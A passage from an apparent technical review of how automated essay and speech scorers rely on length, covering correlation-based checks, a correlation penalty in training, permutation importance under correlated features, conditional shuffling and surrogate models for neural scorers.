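*Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* gives the same formula for ordinary linear regression. It also cites a simulation in which a predictor's correlation with the predicted outcome rose when the model left out another strong predictor. Something similar probably happens with ModernBERT, whose input is transcripts, without pronunciation. The unpredicted part of the mark, e, contains both the raters' inconsistency and everything they heard that the transcript does not record. Some of the excess may therefore come from missing information, which is closer to Messick's construct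 underrepresentation than to a learned preference for long answers.

### Where the explanation fails

The formula is exact for Pearson correlations, but the published figures are Spearman correlations. This probably matters little, because if the quantities followed a joint normal distribution, converting the figures to Pearson, applying the formula and converting back would give 0.865 instead of 0.869. The submission marks are also averages of standardised marks for the separate parts, so even a perfect predictor of each part might not fit the formula exactly.

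For the audio marker, the formula gives an impossible correlation for word count, 0.659/0.612 = 1.08. So wav2vec's marks cannot be close to the best prediction that the recordings allow. Ranking the learners by word count alone would agree with the human marks better than wav2vec did. For speaking time the formula gives 0.735, near the observed 0.705, but that match means little because the assumption behind the formula has already failed.

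Qwen's results also cast doubt on the assumption that ModernBERT is an ideal marker. An ideal marker is as accurate as the text allows, and any other marker that is almost as accurate must give almost the same marks. If ModernBERT were ideal, Qwen's marks would correlate 0.755/0.758 = 0.996 with ModernBERT's. The correlation between Qwen's marks and word count could then be no lower than about 0.82, but it was 0.733. Sampling error might explain this, since a true gap in accuracy of 0.03 would lower the limit to 0.70, and 300 submissions are too few to rule out a gap of that size. But taken at face value, the figures mean a marker can be just as accurate with a weaker connection to length. A test provider choosing between the two would have good reason to prefer Qwen, even if ModernBERT's excess is not evidence of a shortcut.

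A marker that predicts well can still be gamed. Knill and colleagues excluded malpractice from the collection, so high accuracy on it is little evidence of how a marker would treat a learner who fills the time by repeating one sentence. The formula holds whether a marker counts words or judges what they convey, as long as it predicts the average human mark on ordinary answers. ModernBERT may well use a length shortcut, but its excess correlation is weak evidence that it does.

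### A penalty on the correlation

Gao and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They trained their markers to minimise

L = −ρ(ŷ, y) + λ ρ(ŷ, z)

The first term rewards agreement with human marks, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises correlation with the chosen feature. Ranks change in jumps, which standard training methods cannot handle, so the team replaced them with a smooth approximation. Many earlier remedies required the feature as an explicit input to the model, but this one needs only the marks and the feature's value for each answer.

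The team raised the penalty weight λ from 0 to 0.30. ModernBERT's correlation with word count fell to the human level at a weight of about 0.13, while agreement stayed at what the team calls a competitive level. Wav2vec's correlation with speaking time reached the human level at about 0.17, and agreement fell moderately. The penalty on word count also reduced ModernBERT's correlation with distinct words, as expected, since the two counts correlate at 0.953. The correlation with the recogniser's confidence changed little until the weight was high.

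Gao and colleagues describe two ways to use the penalty. A test provider can match the correlation found in human marks, or go below it to discourage malpractice and accept less accurate marks. They warn that the second option, at high penalty weights, can reduce agreement with human marks so much that fitting the machine marks to the human scale would reverse their order, because higher machine marks would predict lower human ones.

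If the derivation is roughly right, the human level is a questionable target even for the first option. Individual human marks correlate at only 0.659 with word count partly because they are noisy, and a marker without that noise would correlate more strongly. Lowering its correlation to 0.659 means giving length less weight than the raters give it on average. That may be a sensible defence against padding, but it doesn't align the marker with human judgement.

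The penalty also controls a correlation across ordinary answers, which is different from how a mark changes when someone pads an answer. It could be satisfied crudely by deducting marks for each word. If the published figures are Pearson correlations, subtracting a multiple of word count from ModernBERT's finished marks could lower their correlation with length to 0.659 and leave agreement with human marks at about 0.72. The result would look aligned, but a useful sentence would lose as many marks as a repeated one of the same length. Gao and colleagues did not lengthen answers and mark them again, so their results do not show whether the penalised markers resist padding.

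### When machine marks follow length less closely

The same comparison can also make a marker look better than it is. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared human marks with zero-shot marks from Llama 3.1 70B on three essay collections. On ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of persuasive essays by American students, human marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with word count, and Llama's had 0.47. On DREsS, a collection of essays by learners of English, the correlations were 0.37 for human marks and 0.39 for Llama's. On ELLIPSE, they were 0.18 and 0.33.

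Kucia and colleagues interpret the ASAP 2.0 result as a sign that Llama kept more strictly to the rubric and avoided the human tendency to confuse length with quality. The correlations do not establish this, because random error in the marks would also lower them. A program that only counted words could show a correlation of 0.47 with length if random error made up 78% of the variation in its marks. Llama is clearly better than such a program, which would correlate only about 0.33 with the human marks, while Llama reached a QWK of 0.60 with its better prompt. But inaccuracy could still explain part of Llama's low correlation with length.

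On ELLIPSE, the excess-correlation criterion would flag Llama. The formula would account for the whole excess if Llama's marks correlated 0.18/0.33 = 0.55 with the human marks. Kucia and colleagues measured agreement with QWK instead, and it was 0.32 at best. Llama marked these essays more severely than the human markers did, by about two-thirds of a point on average, which would have lowered QWK but not the correlation. The ELLIPSE figures therefore don't show whether Llama gives length too much weight.

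Comparing the machine's marks with the average of several raters' marks, instead of one rater's, would remove much of the noise. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) has suitable data. It reports correlations with linguistic features as part of a broader set of checks on automated markers of French exam essays, and each of its 961 essays for testing generalisation has marks from at least nine raters. Suppose any two raters' marks correlate 0.67 and their errors are independent. A feature that correlates 0.50 with one rater's marks would then correlate about 0.59 with the average of nine. If the machine's marks also correlated 0.59 with the feature, the machine would seem to over-reward it compared with one rater, but not compared with the panel.

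### Thirty-three features of undergraduate work

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to many features at once. The team collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham had marked as part of students' degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each assignment zero-shot on the same 0–100 scale. The team used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and to set the weights for averaging the three models' marks into a combined mark, and reported results on the other 608.

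The 33 features covered vocabulary, readability, sentence structure, cohesion, errors and word count. Many of them measure nearly the same thing; five, for example, are readability formulas. The team therefore used principal component analysis, which replaces overlapping features with a smaller number of uncorrelated combinations. Six components preserved 79.8% of the variation in the features. For each set of marks, Corsi and colleagues then fitted

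mark = a + b₁PC₁ + … + b₆PC₆ + institution + error

Each coefficient b is the difference in marks that goes with one more unit of a component when the other components and the institution stay the same. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Component | Human marks | Combined machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary richness | 0.58 (0.14) | 0.73 (0.06) |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 (0.17) | 0.34 (0.08) |
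| Length and information density | 0.98 (0.19) | 0.84 (0.09) |
| Lexical density versus cohesion | −0.11 (0.22) | 0.01 (0.10) |
| Conversational versus formal style | −0.52 (0.26) | 0.14 (0.12) |
| Informal style | 0.14 (0.41) | −0.11 (0.19) |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.111 | 0.385 |

The components and the institution together explained 11.1% of the variation in human marks and 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks. Averaging the marks of several models raises the second figure because it removes some of each model's quirks, but the figure for each model alone was still between 32.0% and 36.5%. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the machines responded more strongly to the surface of the writing and also rewarded sentence complexity, which had no detectable weight in the human marks.

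The earlier caution partly applies to the first conclusion. By the same logic as for the correlations, an ideal marker's R² rises to the human R² divided by the square of the marker's correlation with human marks. The combined marks had a correlation of 0.468 with the human marks, so an ideal marker with that level of agreement would have an R² of 0.111/0.468² = 0.51. The observed R² of 0.385 is well below this, so the gap in R² is not by itself evidence of excessive reliance.

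However, these models are probably far from ideal. Human markers and machines read the same assignments, so the ideal mark would be the average of many human marks. Its squared correlation with a single human mark would equal the correlation between two independent markers, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in studies of university marking cited by Corsi and colleagues. Even at 0.47, the ideal mark would correlate 0.69 with a single human mark, and its R² would be only 0.111/0.47 = 0.24. All three models had a lower correlation with the human marks and a higher R², so inconsistent human marking explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. The evidence against these models is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence against ModernBERT, although it depends on marker agreement from other courses, because each assignment in this collection had only one mark.

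The coefficients are a better test than R². Noise in the human marks makes their coefficients less precise but does not shrink them, so an ideal marker should have the same coefficients as the humans. The machines' coefficients are slightly lower than the human ones on length and information density, and slightly higher on vocabulary richness. Sampling error could easily explain each of these differences. So there is no sign that the machines gave more marks per unit of length than the human markers did. Length accounts for a larger share of the variation in the machine marks partly because those marks vary less overall.

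The machine and human coefficients on sentence complexity are not clearly different, although only the machine coefficient is statistically significant. The human coefficient of 0.01 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.34, which just reaches the machine value. The difference on conversational versus formal style is larger relative to the standard errors, but Corsi and colleagues do not discuss it, presumably because neither coefficient passed the usual significance threshold. Regressing the gap between the machine and human marks on the six components would test both differences directly.

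Noise may also explain much of why all three models gave marks closer to the middle of the scale than the human marks were. On average, the combined mark was 11.6 points above the human mark for assignments that humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 below it for those with first-class marks. But an ideal marker would also bunch its marks, because an extreme human mark is more likely than a middling one to contain a large error. With a correlation of 0.468, its marks would rise by only about 0.22 points for each extra point from the human marker, while the combined marks rose by 0.27. When the team stretched Claude's marks to match the human spread, the average error was 0.87 points larger than after a simple correction for severity.

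The results also differed by university. The combined machine marks correlated more strongly than the human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham. These counts are less precise than they seem, because the features overlap and the test set had only 138 assignments from Nottingham and 106 from Cambridge. Still, each model used the same prompt design at every university, so an audit at Manchester Metropolitan alone would have been a poor guide to the results at Nottingham.

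Pooling the universities can also hide a relationship between length and marks. Across all 608 assignments, human marks correlated reliably with only five features. Word count was not one of them, although the length component was the strongest predictor of human marks in the regression. This is probably because Cambridge assignments were the shortest on average (1,325 words) and had the highest marks, while Manchester Metropolitan's were the longest (1,730 words) and had lower marks. That difference works against any tendency for longer assignments to get higher marks within each university. The regression allows for it by including the institution, but the pooled correlations do not.

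## Permutation importance when features are correlated

A scorer's marks can correlate with a feature that is not among its inputs, as Qwen's marks did with the speech recogniser's confidence. When a scorer takes named features as inputs, an auditor can shuffle one feature's values among the texts and measure how the output changes. Leo Breiman introduced this test, permutation importance, in 2001 for random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. It works for any model whose inputs are columns of numbers, one for each feature, but auditors cannot use it directly on neural scorers that take raw text as input.

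When features are correlated, permutation importance can understate a feature's importance because another feature carries the same information. It can also overstate the feature's importance because shuffling produces combinations of values that did not appear in the training data.

### Shuffling one column at a time

An audit of word count, for instance, has five steps:

1. Score a set of texts with the trained model and calculate its error against the human marks.
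2. Reassign the word counts among the texts at random, leaving every other feature where it was.
3. Score the altered rows with the same model and calculate the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second, then repeat with fresh shuffles and average the differences.
5. Restore the word counts and move on to the next feature.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, restate Breiman's formula. Written as an average per text, it is

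importance of j = (1/n) Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Here f is the model, xᵢ is the list of feature values for text i, yᵢ is the human mark, and L is a measure of error such as the squared difference. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) calls this kind of quantity model reliance, because it describes one fixed model. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no retraining.

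### Estonian exam texts

*Towards interpretable models for language proficiency assessment* (Allkivi, 2026) applied permutation importance to models that assign Estonian learners' writing to one of four levels, A2 to C1, on the standard European scale of language proficiency. The main collection had 720 exam texts from 2017–2020, 180 at each level. Allkivi trained the models on 600 of them and kept 120 as a first test set. A second test set had 398 exam texts from 2010. Allkivi shuffled each feature ten times and averaged the fall in accuracy. For the 2010 texts, which were unevenly divided among the levels, Allkivi used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy at each level.

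One model used five vocabulary features: the number of lemmas (distinct dictionary words), the abstractness of the nouns, and three indices of lexical diversity. It was 87.5% accurate on the first test set and 76.6% on the second. Lemma count had by far the highest importance on both, at 0.60 and 0.51, so shuffling it alone reduced accuracy to about 27% and 26%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four levels.

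Lemma count partly measures length. The average rises from 33.5 at A2 to 147.3 at C1, but the exams also ask for longer texts at higher levels, from at least 30 words at A2 to about 250 at C1. Each text is labelled with the level of the exam that the candidate took and passed, so a model can recover much of the label from the prescribed length. Allkivi cautions that word count, lemma count and similar features would not carry over to less standardised writing.

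A second model used only word count, syllable count and average word length, and was 93.3% accurate on the first test set. Word count and syllable count had similar importance. Another model, which used only syllable count and average word length, classified as many texts correctly at each level. On the 2010 texts it was one point less accurate, at 83.3% against 84.3%. The three-feature model relied on word count, but the task could be done almost as well without it. The two models also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing word count.

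The third model combined 23 features of all kinds and reached 97.5% on the first test set and 79.6% on the second. The most important features included the numbers of sentences, words, syllables and lemmas, along with noun abstractness and some grammatical forms. The rankings differed lower down. Average sentence length and SMOG, a readability index, mattered more on the newer texts, while word length and the types of pronoun mattered more on the older ones. Summed by type, the importances came out in the same order on both sets:

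| Type of feature | 2017–2020 texts | 2010 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Morphological | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.20 |

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both columns describe the same fitted model and the features probably overlap in similar ways in both sets of texts. The sums are also hard to interpret. If every text were given all of another text's feature values, accuracy would fall to about 25%, a drop of 0.73 on the first set and 0.55 on the second. The drops for the three feature types add up to 0.39 on the first set, which is too little, and 0.82 on the second, which is too much even though the sum leaves out the model's one feature for grammatical errors. On the newer texts, the unshuffled features probably still indicated the right level. The older texts may lie closer to the boundaries between levels, where disturbing almost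 any feature causes a mistake.

Allkivi recognises part of the problem. The diversity indices correlate above 0.7 with one another, which may lower all their importance scores. One index had a slightly negative score on the 2010 texts, which suggests that the model would do better without it, but because of the correlation Allkivi recommends testing a model without that index before discarding it.

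### Two graders that almost agree

An invented example shows how far a shared signal can distort the scores. Let w be a text's word count and d its number of distinct words, both standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that they correlate at 0.953, as in the Speak & Improve recordings. Grader A uses word count only, and Grader B gives each count half the weight:

A = w

B = 0.5w + 0.5d

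The variance of B is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.953 = 0.9765. Its covariance with A is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.953, also 0.9765. The correlation between the two graders is therefore 0.9765/√0.9765, or about 0.99. On ordinary texts, hardly anyone could tell them apart by their scores. The table shows the mean squared change in score under three kinds of shuffling and, in the last row, the mean squared error of a replacement grader.

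| Audit | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle word count | 2 | 0.5 |
| Shuffle both counts together | 2 | 1.95 |
| Shuffle only what distinct words do not predict | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Drop word count and refit | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Shuffling word count alone replaces w with the value from another text. The squared difference between two unrelated values, each with a variance of 1, averages 2, so that is the result for Grader A. Grader B's score moves half as far, so its result is a quarter of that, or 0.5. These figures show how strongly each grader responds to word count when the number of distinct words stays the same, which is roughly what happens when a student repeats a paragraph. Grader B resists that trick better, but 0.5 is a badly misleading measure of its reliance on length in general.

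**Shuffling both counts together**, called grouped permutation, gives each text the pair of values from another text. Each text then gets the grader's score for an unrelated text, so the average squared change is twice the variance of the scores: 2 for Grader A and 2 × 0.9765 = 1.95 for Grader B. This measures how much the score depends on the size of a text, as measured by either count, which is closer to what happens when a student writes more in the usual way. The values must stay paired, because shuffling the two columns separately would give 1.48 for Grader B and create many impossible texts. Grader B's two single-feature importances add up to only 1, and Hooker and Mentch point out that no single-feature measure they discuss can recover the joint one.

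**Conditional permutation** shuffles only the part of word count that distinct words do not predict. The best linear prediction of w is 0.953d, which leaves a remainder with a variance of 1 − 0.953² = 0.092. Swapping remainders between texts produces a mean squared change of 2 × 0.092 = 0.18 in Grader A's score and a quarter of that, 0.05, in Grader B's. These values measure how much each grader uses the information that only word count provides. They are low because word count provides very little information that distinct words do not. Even Grader A, which only counts words, gets 0.18, so a low value is not evidence against a shortcut.

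**Drop-and-refit** removes word count and trains a new grader on distinct words. If the new grader is trained to reproduce Grader A's scores, the best it can do is 0.953d, with a mean squared error of 0.092. For Grader B, only half of word count is missing, so the error is a quarter as large, 0.02. Both errors are half of the conditional ones, because refitting leaves out one remainder while shuffling swaps two. This audit tests whether a developer could do without the column. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici call this algorithm reliance, as distinct from the reliance of a particular model.

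Developers would normally refit to human marks. If Graders A and B were trained on the same data, they would then have the same replacement, so drop-and-refit can reveal little about how two existing graders differ. It is also a poor guide to fixing a grader. Grader A's replacement has no access to word count, but its scores still correlate 0.953 with word count.

Their model class reliance addresses a related problem by giving the lowest and highest importance a feature has among all models that predict about equally well. A third grader, 1.5w − 0.5d, differs from Grader A by 0.5(w − d), as far as Grader B does in the opposite direction, and it also correlates at 0.99 with A. Its importance for word count is 2 × 1.5² = 4.5. The three graders give nearly the same scores, but their importances for word count are 0.5, 2 and 4.5, and the third would be the easiest to fool by repetition.

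### A change in score or a rise in error

The first three audits in the table measure changes in the score, whereas Breiman's formula measures a rise in error. For a linear grader with weight b on standardised word count and no average error, the two are connected by

rise in squared error = 2b² + 2b × Cov(y − f, w)

where y − f is the human mark minus the grader's mark. If a grader's errors are unrelated to word count, the last term is zero and the two measures agree. That is the case for a least-squares fit on its own training texts.

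Error-based importance and the change in score can disagree completely for a grader that gives length too much weight. Suppose that the human marks have nothing to do with word count, but a school uses Grader A anyway. The covariance is then −1, and the rise in error is 2 − 2 = 0. Every mark Grader A gives depends on word count, but shuffling word count does no harm because those marks were already worthless as predictions of the human marks. Error-based importance shows how much a feature helps a model predict the marks in the test set. To measure reliance, an auditor should also record the change in score.

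### Texts that could not exist

The altered rows cause the opposite error. After shuffling, a row may describe an impossible text, such as one with 60 words, 150 of them distinct, and many other rows are possible but extremely unusual. If the two standardised counts follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.953, they differ by more than one standard deviation in about one text in a thousand, but in nearly half of the rows after an ordinary shuffle. Much of the measured importance then depends on how the model behaves where it had no training data.

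Hooker and Mentch examined the consequences in a simulation with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome was

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

The first two features were correlated in some runs, and the others were always independent. Since the first five have the same weight, they should tie. The team trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 cases, and repeated this 50 times. With no correlation, all three models gave the correct ranking. With a correlation parameter of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger weight. The linear regression still ranked the features correctly.

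The team also varied the correlation and the number of training cases, this time with a weight of 0.8 on x₁ and x₂. Small training sets produced overrating even at modest correlations. More data removed the effect when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when it was strong. Collections of marked essays often have only a few hundred or a few thousand texts, and their length features correlate very strongly, so this error seems likely there.

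A smaller simulation shows how this happens. In it, y depended only on x₁, and x₂ was irrelevant but closely correlated with x₁. The random forest learned this well where it had data, but it had almost no training cases with high x₁ and low x₂. For such inputs, each tree used an average from one of the two nearest groups, where both features were high or both were low, depending on which feature it happened to split on. Shuffling x₂ created such inputs, so it changed the forest's predictions and made x₂ look important. The neural networks failed less systematically. Networks trained on similar data disagreed more as inputs got farther from that data, and these fluctuations also counted as importance.

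For an essay grader, the equivalent would be a long text with few distinct words. Some trees would score it like the long essays in the training data and others like the short ones, even if the number of distinct words did not affect the human marks.

### Why linear models escape

A linear model extends the same slope in every direction, so unfamiliar combinations do not change how it treats a feature. Hooker and Mentch make this exact in their first theorem. For a least-squares model with weight βⱼ on feature j, the expected importance, summed over the texts, is

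2βⱼ² Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

The proof splits the rise in squared error into the squared change in the prediction and a cross-term with the model's original errors. The cross-term averages to zero because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every feature. The remaining term depends only on the feature's weight and spread, not on its correlation with other features. For standardised features, with squared error averaged rather than summed, the rise is 2β², which gives the values of 2 and 0.5 for the two graders.

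Linear models thus avoid the extrapolation error, but the first error affects them as much as any other model. Correlation also makes their weights unstable. At a correlation of 0.953, the standard error of each weight is about 3.3 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. A developer who trained a linear grader on each of two samples of essays might get something like Grader A from one and Grader B from the other. The importance of word count would then differ fourfold between the graders, with no practical difference in their marks.

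### Hooker and Mentch's remedies

Besides conditional permutation and drop-and-refit, Hooker and Mentch tested two combinations. In permute-and-relearn, the auditor shuffles a feature in the training data and trains a new model, which learns to ignore it. The number of features stays the same, which makes the old and new models easier to compare statistically. In condition-and-relearn, the auditor replaces the feature with values drawn from its distribution given the other features, then trains a new model. All four methods avoid evaluating a model in regions where it has no training data.

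In the ten-feature simulation, the four methods produced the same ranking, up to random variation, for every type of model. But all of them gave x₁ and x₂ less importance when the two features were correlated. Hooker and Mentch call this a compensation effect, and the same effect reduced Grader A's importance from 2 to 0.18. These remedies avoid overrating correlated features, but they underrate a signal that several features share. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain the model. This would catch Grader B, but only if the auditor already suspects which features belong together.

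The choice of method can change which features look important on real data. In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant under permute-and-relearn. Hooker and Mentch warn that someone who selected features using the ordinary permutation ranking might have kept temperature and left out the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

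### Conditional shuffling on a normal scale

Conditional permutation needs a good account of how each feature depends on the others. The simplest version predicts the feature from the rest, shuffles the prediction errors and adds them back, but it can still produce values outside the possible range. An error from a long essay may be far too large for a short one. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a correction:

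1. Convert each feature to a normal scale by rank, so that the median becomes 0 and a value at the 84th percentile becomes about 1.
2. Predict the chosen feature from the others on this scale.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The last step can only return values within the feature's observed range. The team proved that the altered rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features fit a Gaussian copula. Features fit a Gaussian copula if they have a joint normal distribution after the conversion to a normal scale, in which case the correlations between pairs fully describe how they depend on one another.

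Borgonovo and colleagues ran the ten-feature simulation again with a correlation of 0.9. The true conditional importance of x₁ and x₂ was 0.033, compared with 0.167 when the features were independent. Their method gave values close to 0.033 for the linear model and the neural network, and its results varied more for the random forest. Ordinary permutation gave roughly 0.167 for the linear model and the network, and higher values for the forest. Hooker and Mentch had found overrating in neural networks too, so the amount of overrating probably depends on how the network is trained.

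The linear model's result of about 0.167 is wrong only if a feature's true importance is its unique contribution, as the team defines it. By that definition, the correct importance of word count for Grader A would be 0.18, and 2 would be an error. But 2 is the better figure for someone who wants to know whether a grader counts words.

Extrapolation is clearer in a test on Boston house prices, where one model was a linear regression with interaction terms, which multiply pairs of features. Under ordinary permutation, the share of land zoned for large plots had an importance of about 220. That is more than the squared error would rise if every house received the prediction for a different house, since the variance of the prices is only 84. With the new method, the importance fell to 0.72. A second method from the same paper, which generates artificial copies of each feature, still gave 54,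 so restricting the shuffle does not give a single answer. Shapley values, another common measure of influence, also relied on absurd predictions. Interaction terms remove the protection against extrapolation that linear models otherwise have, and a regression for essays that multiplies length by vocabulary would lose it too.

The simulation satisfied the copula assumption by design, but the assumption is doubtful for word counts. In a very short text, nearly every word is distinct, so the total word count and the distinct word count are almost equal. Long texts vary much more in how often they repeat words. A Gaussian copula makes the relationship between ranks equally strong for short and long texts, so the method could generate a row for a short text with more distinct words than total words. An auditor should check the altered rows for such cases before trusting the result.

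### Comparing texts of similar length

A less demanding control is to divide the texts into bands of similar length and measure importance within each band. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) provide a useful example in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. Their classifier, which judges authorship rather than quality, is a logistic regression that uses 14 stylistic features to separate human writing from the output of eight language models. It was 91.74% accurate across about 45,000 texts.

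Lexical diversity, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, was the classifier's most important feature. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so its importance might have come from length. To test this, Shan and colleagues removed the word and sentence counts from the features and retrained the classifier, which lowered accuracy only to 90.98%. Removing the longest tenth of the texts lowered it to 91.64%. They also split the texts into four equal groups by length and trained a separate classifier on each, and lexical diversity was the most important feature in all four.

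| Length group | Accuracy | Importance of lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.96% | 0.449 |
| Second | 93.65% | 0.355 |
| Third | 90.22% | 0.216 |
| Longest | 95.27% | 0.362 |

The ranking is good evidence that lexical diversity was not merely a substitute for length, but the importances are puzzlingly large. Shan and colleagues describe their measure as permute-and-relearn, which means shuffling a feature in the training data and retraining the classifier. In the shortest group, a fall of 0.449 would leave an accuracy of about 48%, no better than chance. A retrained classifier should do much better than that, because it would still have 13 intact features, including some that the paper found informative. The figures look more like ordinary permutation without retraining. If so, they show how heavily the fitted classifiers weighted lexical diversity, but are weaker evidence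 of whether classifiers could do as well without it.

The same control suits text graders. Shuffling the number of distinct words within a narrow band of text length amounts to a conditional permutation and doesn't require a copula. Grader A's scores would not change. For Grader B, the mean squared change would be 0.05 if the texts in each band had exactly the same length. Wider bands would include some of the effect of length. If the counts are normally distributed, ten equal-sized groups would give about 0.06 and four would give 0.11, more than double the fully controlled value. Quartiles may therefore be too coarse for features that follow length as closely as distinct words do.

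Stratification holds length constant, so it cannot measure how much a grader relies on length itself. It also requires texts of similar length that deserve different marks, and the Estonian exams have few of these. Texts average 47 words at A2, 112 at B1, 183 at B2 and 258 at C1, so a band from 90 to 130 words would contain mostly B1 texts. A model could be right most of the time there by always answering B1, and shuffling any feature would barely change its accuracy.

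## Explaining a neural scorer through a surrogate model

A neural scorer that takes an essay as raw text has no word-count column for an auditor to shuffle. It can still use length. Gao and colleagues point out that such networks absorb it implicitly, from the positions of the words and from the way the network combines them. Methods that trace a score back to individual words are of limited help, because length is not a property of any one word. Auditors therefore often turn to a surrogate model, a simpler model trained on named features to imitate the scorer:

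1. Run the scorer on a collection of texts and keep its marks.
2. Calculate named features of each text, such as word count or average sentence length.
3. Train the surrogate to predict the scorer's marks from those features.
4. Compare the surrogate's marks with the scorer's on texts held back from training.
5. Audit the surrogate in place of the scorer.

The closeness of the two sets of marks is the surrogate's fidelity. With sᵢ for the scorer's mark on text i, gᵢ for the surrogate's, and s̄ for the scorer's average mark, the usual measure is

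fidelity R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²

Fidelity is 1 when the surrogate matches the scorer's marks exactly and 0 when it does no better than giving every text the scorer's average mark. The formula does not use human marks, so a surrogate can be very faithful to a scorer that marks badly.

### A regression on translation metrics

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, applied the idea to translation metrics built on BERT and similar networks. These metrics agreed with human judgements much better than older ones that counted matching words, and researchers typically assumed that they measured similarity of meaning. The team tested this with a linear regression:

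metric score = α × meaning + β × syntax + γ × word overlap + δ × morphology + error

Meaning was a human rating of how adequately the translation expressed what the reference said. The syntax score compared the grammatical trees of the two sentences and ignored the words. Word overlap was the share of words in one sentence that also occur in the other, in any order. The morphology score compared word vectors that the team adjusted to bring words with the same grammatical form closer together. The team standardised all the variables, so the weights are comparable. The table shows four of the metrics on data from WMT, an annual translation competition.

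| Metric | Meaning | Syntax | Word overlap | Morphology | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| XMoverScore | 0.37 | −0.08 | 0.40 | – | 0.39 |

MoverScore, BERTScore and BLEURT compare a translation with a human reference. For the nine metrics of this type, the regression explained between 42% and 76% of the variation in scores, and it gave word overlap a positive weight in all nine cases. XMoverScore compares the translation directly with its source, which was in Chinese here. For metrics of that type, the regression explained at most 39% of the variation.

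The weights on overlap do not prove that the metrics reward shared words themselves. Human ratings of meaning are noisy, and better translations tend to share more words with the reference. Even if a metric judged meaning perfectly, the surrogate would still give overlap some weight, because overlap would pick up differences in quality that the ratings missed.

After the regression, Kaster and colleagues tested the metrics themselves. Each item had an original sentence, a paraphrase worded differently, and a false match that kept nearly all the original words. One original was "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California". Its paraphrase said that a shark had injured the child, who was diving for lobsters, and its false match changed "lobster dive" to "dive lobster". Across 1,452 items, average word overlap with the original was 0.49 for the paraphrases and 0.99 for the false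 matches. The metrics clearly scored the false matches higher.

On 100 items from another collection, where even the paraphrases had an overlap of 0.84, the metrics slightly favored the paraphrases. MoverScore and BERTScore leaned more towards the false matches than two metrics with lower weights on overlap, as the regression would predict. The paraphrases also changed the sentence structure, so the test does not isolate the effect of overlap, but it shows that the metrics make the kind of mistake the regression suggested.

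The regression also helped in choosing which metrics to combine. Averaging metrics whose regression weights differed, such as BERTScore and a metric that depended more on meaning, improved agreement with human judgements by 8% to 13% over the best single metric. Averaging metrics with similar weights helped less and often lowered agreement.

### Six random forests for six essay scorers

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, used surrogates to explain essay scorers and interpreted a surrogate only if its fidelity was high enough. Their data were about 12,700 responses to each of three writing prompts, written by American pupils in grades 6 and 8. Human raters had given each response one mark for Expression (development, organisation and style) and one for Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage). The researchers fine-tuned a separate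 copy of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model related to BERT, for each prompt and trait. The six scorers agreed with the human marks at a QWK of about 0.78 to 0.89.

They then calculated 61 features of each response and compared four kinds of surrogate. Three were linear regressions on a few summary scores condensed from the features. The fourth was a random forest of 100 trees that used the features individually.

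| Surrogate | Fidelity (R²) across the six scorers |
|---|---|
| Six feature groups chosen by theory | 0.33–0.57 |
| Clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
| Statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81–0.95 |

The forest had the highest fidelity for every scorer, although its test was harder. It was tested on the fifth of the responses held back from training, while the other methods were tested on the same responses their regressions were fitted to. Hemenway and Wolfe note that they cannot tell whether the forest did better because it allows for curves and interactions or because the other methods lost information by averaging features together. A linear regression on all 61 separate features would have helped settle this.

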